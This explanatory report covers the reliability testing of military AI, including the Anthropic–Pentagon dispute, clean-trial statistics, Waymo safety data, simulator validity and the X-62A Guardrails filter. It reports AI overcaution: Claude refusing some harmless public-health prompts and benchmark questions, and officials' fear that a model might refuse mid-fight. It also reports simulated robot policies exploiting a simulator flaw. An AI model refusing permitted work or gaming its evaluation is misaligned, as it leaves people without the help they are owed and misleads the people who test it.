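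The department's main reply was that a supplier should not decide how the military uses its tools. According to the court's order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said department rules on autonomy already covered questions such as how to stop a drone swarm that arrives too fast for people to react. According to SecurityWeek, he also rejected case-by-case exceptions because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years.

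The two sides disagreed less about the weapons than this suggests. Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said the department did not want to develop AI weapons "that operate without human involvement", Newswav reports. But Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that a January memo from the department apparently removed a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If so, Parnell was describing the department's current intentions, which a later official could change.

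Whereas Anthropic mainly feared that a model would attack the wrong target, Michael feared that it would fail to act when soldiers needed it. Fortune (2026) reports his concern that the software might go down, or that a guardrail or refusal might stop it in the middle of a fight and leave troops at risk. Reducing one risk can increase the other, because a model that stops whenever it is unsure will sometimes stop when it should act.

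There is some evidence for Michael's concern. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6 per cent of the time on the harmless questions in Humanity's First Exam, which lowered its strict score by 4.4 points. The court found, however, that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running in a national security system, so the company could not switch it off during a battle. The model could still refuse requests because of its training.

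Amodei's statement includes no error rates. Anthropic's warning is more credible than a sales claim because it was against a use of the company's own product, but Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution. The officials who replied gave no test results showing that current models could choose targets reliably.

Humanity's First Exam supports caution, although it has nothing to do with weapons. The models were weakest at interpreting pictures, which a weapon would probably need to do before attacking. Time pressure could lower their performance further, since GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score fell by 18 to 20 points when it reasoned less, and a drone swarm would leave little time to reason. Michael's example, shooting down drones over a base, may also be a poor fit for a language model. The goal is fairly clear, and a fast, specialised tracking system would probably do it better. Deciding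 whether a person on the ground is a combatant requires much more judgment.

The dispute then moved to the courts. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. Michael says Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's terms, but their acceptance does not show that their models are more reliable. The government has since conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

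In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, but said the department could choose any supplier it liked. A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

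On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree. Both rulings concern the government's powers and its treatment of a supplier, and neither court had to decide whether a model can choose targets reliably.

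## How much testing would show that a system is reliable enough?

Neither side in the dispute over Claude said how many errors would be too many, or how many trials it would take to show that a model made fewer. The number of trials needed to show that errors fall below a given rate can be calculated in the same way for a drone, a driverless car or a language model, but making those trials resemble the conditions of use is harder.

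### What an average leaves out

An average score usually measures the share of small tasks a system gets right, while reliability is the probability that it completes the whole job. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives the example of a program that inspects large items by dividing each into as many as 30 images. If the program judges 95 per cent of images correctly, it has a 78.5 per cent chance of making at least one mistake on an item divided into 30 images (1 − 0.95^30). A mission of ten steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, succeeds about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). For the mission to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time.

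These calculations assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster in a few items, as they did in Humanity's First Exam, more items will have no errors than the calculations predict.

An average can also favour the wrong system, because it ignores how severe each error is. Suppose one program makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, each time mistaking a truck for a tank. Another makes only five, but in one of them it mistakes an ambulance for a rocket launcher. The second program has the better average, but most commanders would prefer the first.

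Severe errors are more dangerous when people don't expect them. Stadelmann and colleagues argue that learned systems can match people on average and still make mistakes that look nonsensical to a person. An officer who checks a target list for typing errors may not notice mistakes of this kind. In one of their hypothetical cases, a system classifies a site as hostile with high confidence because the site resembles hostile ones from earlier wars, although civilians now use it to distribute supplies. A person checking the result would object only if they knew that the site's use had changed.

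They go too far in suggesting that a system's confidence reveals almost nothing about whether it is right. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents' stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. But that match can disappear in unfamiliar conditions, as it probably did with the Air Force's missile detector.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose that a system fails each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After a clean run, testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

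(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 27 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing 99 per cent reliability takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing 99.9 per cent takes about 3,000. Even if the X-62A's 27 intercepts under AI control came from 27 attempts, with no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 10 per cent.

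A good system can fail such a test by bad luck. A system that is exactly 99 per cent reliable gets through 300 trials without a failure only about 5 per cent of the time, and one that is 99.9 per cent reliable does so 74 per cent of the time. Testers can allow for this by running a longer test that permits some failures. To show 99 per cent reliability, they need 473 trials if they permit one failure and 628 if they permit two. They have to choose the rule in advance, because a developer who is free to stop at any point can keep testing until the results look good. Engineers also tend to change the software after a failure, which makes the earlier trials weaker evidence about the new version.

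### Eleven billion miles

Road deaths are so rare per mile that safety tests must cover enormous distances. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they matched or beat that rate.

| What the test should show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
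|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended pilot studies, other methods of testing, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

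Driverless fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same areas, which works out at about 3 crashes instead of 58. Luck could explain 3 crashes if 9 were expected, but not if 58 were. An improvement so much larger than 20 per cent can be detected in far fewer miles.

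Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, so it doesn't apply if every death counts regardless of fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died.

An independent study supports the company's main claim. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes overall, counting all those a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes, over its longer record, is 82 per cent. The institute could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other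 companies don't publish their driverless mileage. It considers the federal data too poor to monitor a large expansion.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers where they operate. But Quartz (2026) reports that analysts warn the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways and includes little or no driving in snow. It combines many versions of the software, so the miles do not all test the same system.

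A very good average can also hide a specific fault. Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped school buses with their lights flashing and stop arms out. When Waymo issued a recall, it reported no collisions in these incidents, so its crash statistics would not have revealed the problem. Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025, but a year later the US road-safety regulator began investigating whether it had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says most of the reported incidents came after the correction. This doesn't prove that the correction failed, because the fleet was also growing.

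### Trials under the wrong conditions

The 3/n rule applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Suppose that a drone completes 3,000 trials in clear weather without a failure, but a tenth of its real missions take place in fog:

failure rate in use = 0.9 × rate in clear weather + 0.1 × rate in fog

If the drone fails 30 per cent of the time in fog, its overall failure rate is at least 3 per cent, thirty times the limit the test seemed to establish. A few dozen trials in fog would almost certainly reveal this, but another 3,000 in clear weather would not.

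Testing under different conditions also multiplies the number of trials. Five kinds of weather, four landscapes and three levels of jamming make 60 combinations, and 300 trials of each would add up to 18,000. Testers can run fewer if they assume that each condition has a separate effect, but that assumption is risky, particularly against an enemy who would look for the worst combination. In experiments by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, simulated walkers coped with several small disturbances one at a time but did much worse when they met them together.

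The trials may not be independent either. In April 2026 driverless taxis run by the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. If a fault can stop the whole fleet at once, a million separate trips would not count as a million independent tests for it.

### When a simulator can replace live trials

Few armed forces could afford 18,000 live missions, so developers want to run most trials in a simulator. This is only useful if simulated results predict real ones. One measure is sim-to-real correlation, which compares the scores of several policies in both settings. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and tᵢ in reality, and s̄ and t̄ are the averages, the correlation is

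r = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[ Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² ]

The correlation between simulated and real scores equals 1 if real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and is close to 0 if simulated scores don't help predict real ones.

The correlation between simulated and real success rates differs from the sim-to-real gap. Suppose that three policies really succeed 60, 50 and 40 per cent of the time. A simulator that scores them 90, 80 and 70 overstates each by 30 points, but its correlation is 1 and it identifies the best policy. A simulator that scores them 40, 50 and 60 gets the average exactly right, but its correlation is −1 and a developer who trusted it would choose the worst policy.

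*A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot navigation experiment in which the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.603 with the simulator's default settings. Simulated robots could slide along walls after hitting them, and the policies had learned to exploit this. When researchers adjusted how the simulator handled collisions, the correlation rose to 0.875. Squaring these correlations shows that simulated scores accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in real scores before the change and 77 per cent after it.

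Simulated results can correlate perfectly with real ones and still not show that a system is reliable. The first simulator in the example picks the right policy but predicts that it will succeed 90 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 60. Testers also need the simulated failure rate to match the real one, which they need live trials to check. Rare failures are the hardest to check because live trials produce so few of them.

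Waymo has used simulation where it has the least road data. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But crashes caused by people can't reveal mistakes that only a driverless car would make. In October 2025, for example, a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in a traffic lane. A car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

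The safety researcher David Woods describes a more general problem called Doyle's catch, after the control engineer John Doyle. Modern simulation and prototyping tools make it fairly easy to demonstrate almost anything if conditions are idealised enough. A successful demonstration is a poor guide to how much work remains to make the system robust enough for real conditions. After the simulated dogfights of 2020, more than five years passed before the X-62A's AI pursued a live target with its own sensor.

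### Military rules and the push for speed

American policy on autonomous weapons takes test conditions into account. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires developers to test both hardware and software, and requires training that helps operators understand what a weapon's autonomy can and can't do "in realistic operational conditions". Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment, unless an exemption applies. The original 2012 version already listed jamming and decoys as possible causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive has no specific testing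 protocols for AI.

An independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees tests of whether new weapons work as intended. Congress created it in 1983 after a series of failures, including deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat, as POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* recounts. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by more than half. He said it did redundant work and slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term, doubted that about 30 people could do its job, CBS News reports.

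A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, including programmes outside their expertise (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). Military Times reported that, as of February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for fielding weapons (*Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026).

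The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 says that "speed wins" and requires monthly reports on how quickly priority projects deploy, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry report that the strategy also created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, and requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons and ordered annual reviews after that, CSIS reports. Regular reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but some Democrats in Congress fear that the administration wants to weaken the safeguards.

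### Field early or test first?

Some evidence comes only from use. Waymo could not have gathered its 271 million miles of driving on a test track, and Ukrainian developers can't learn from a test range which decoy Russian troops will try next. Waiting can also do harm. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. An army under attack could make a similar argument for a drone that often misses but is still better than the alternative.

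The 30-day deadline makes more sense for some kinds of AI than for others. Testers can ask a language model 3,000 questions in a day, but they could not carry out 3,000 live missile shots. In 30 days they could learn a good deal about a model that summarises reports, though much less about one that helps choose targets against an enemy who is trying to deceive it.

But the conditions for learning from driverless cars in use are unusually good. Companies have to report crashes, police records show how people drive on the same streets, and a regulator can investigate a fault. In war, a drone that misses may leave nothing to examine, and an army may never discover that it struck the wrong people. Early use also lets the enemy study the system. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators learn to distrust and avoid a model if nobody has worked out how it fails.

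Fielding systems early therefore requires more people to record and investigate failures. The argument that the military can field systems quickly and learn from their use is hard to reconcile with cuts to the office that checks whether weapons work. In a separate report, GAO recommends involving testers from the start, repeating tests as a design changes, getting regular feedback from users, and using digital twins, which are simulations matched to a particular real system. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five.

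### Filters that limit a policy in flight

Engineers can also limit what a policy can do, which reduces how much they have to prove about it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a safety filter called Guardrails on the X-62A. The filter takes commands from a human or AI pilot and changes them only when the aircraft gets close to a limit, such as a minimum altitude.

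Guardrails uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to predict what would happen if it began a backup manoeuvre immediately. In these tests, the manoeuvre was a level turn of up to 180 degrees. The filter finds the smallest safety margin, h, along the predicted path, and then blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ = e^(−βh)

The number β controls how early the filter steps in. With β = 1, the backup has about 5 per cent of the control when h is 3, 37 per cent when h is 1, and all of it when h reaches 0. The pilot regains control as the aircraft moves away from the limit.

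In September 2024 the filter completed all 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot tried to fly below the 18,700-foot floor, above the 22,700-foot ceiling and into a forbidden area, and the filter prevented it each time. The filter used a simpler method to limit g-force, capping the amount the pilot could request. The aircraft exceeded that cap by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than they did in the model.

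On their own, 14 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 19 per cent. But the filter is also supported by a proof that the aircraft will stay within its limits if the model of its flight is correct. The model treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, so the proof does not fully cover a real F-16. Still, a simple model of altitude and turning is much easier to check than every action a neural network might take.

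The flights also don't show how well the filter would work with an AI pilot. When the human pilot kept pushing against the altitude limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. An AI pilot that had never trained with the filter might cause this bouncing more often.

Guardrails can enforce only limits that engineers can express as a formula and the aircraft can measure. An altitude limit is easy to enforce this way, but engineers have no formula for whether the people beside a vehicle are soldiers. A guardrail could stop a weapon from firing outside a permitted area, but testers would still have to count how often the weapon chose the wrong target inside that area.
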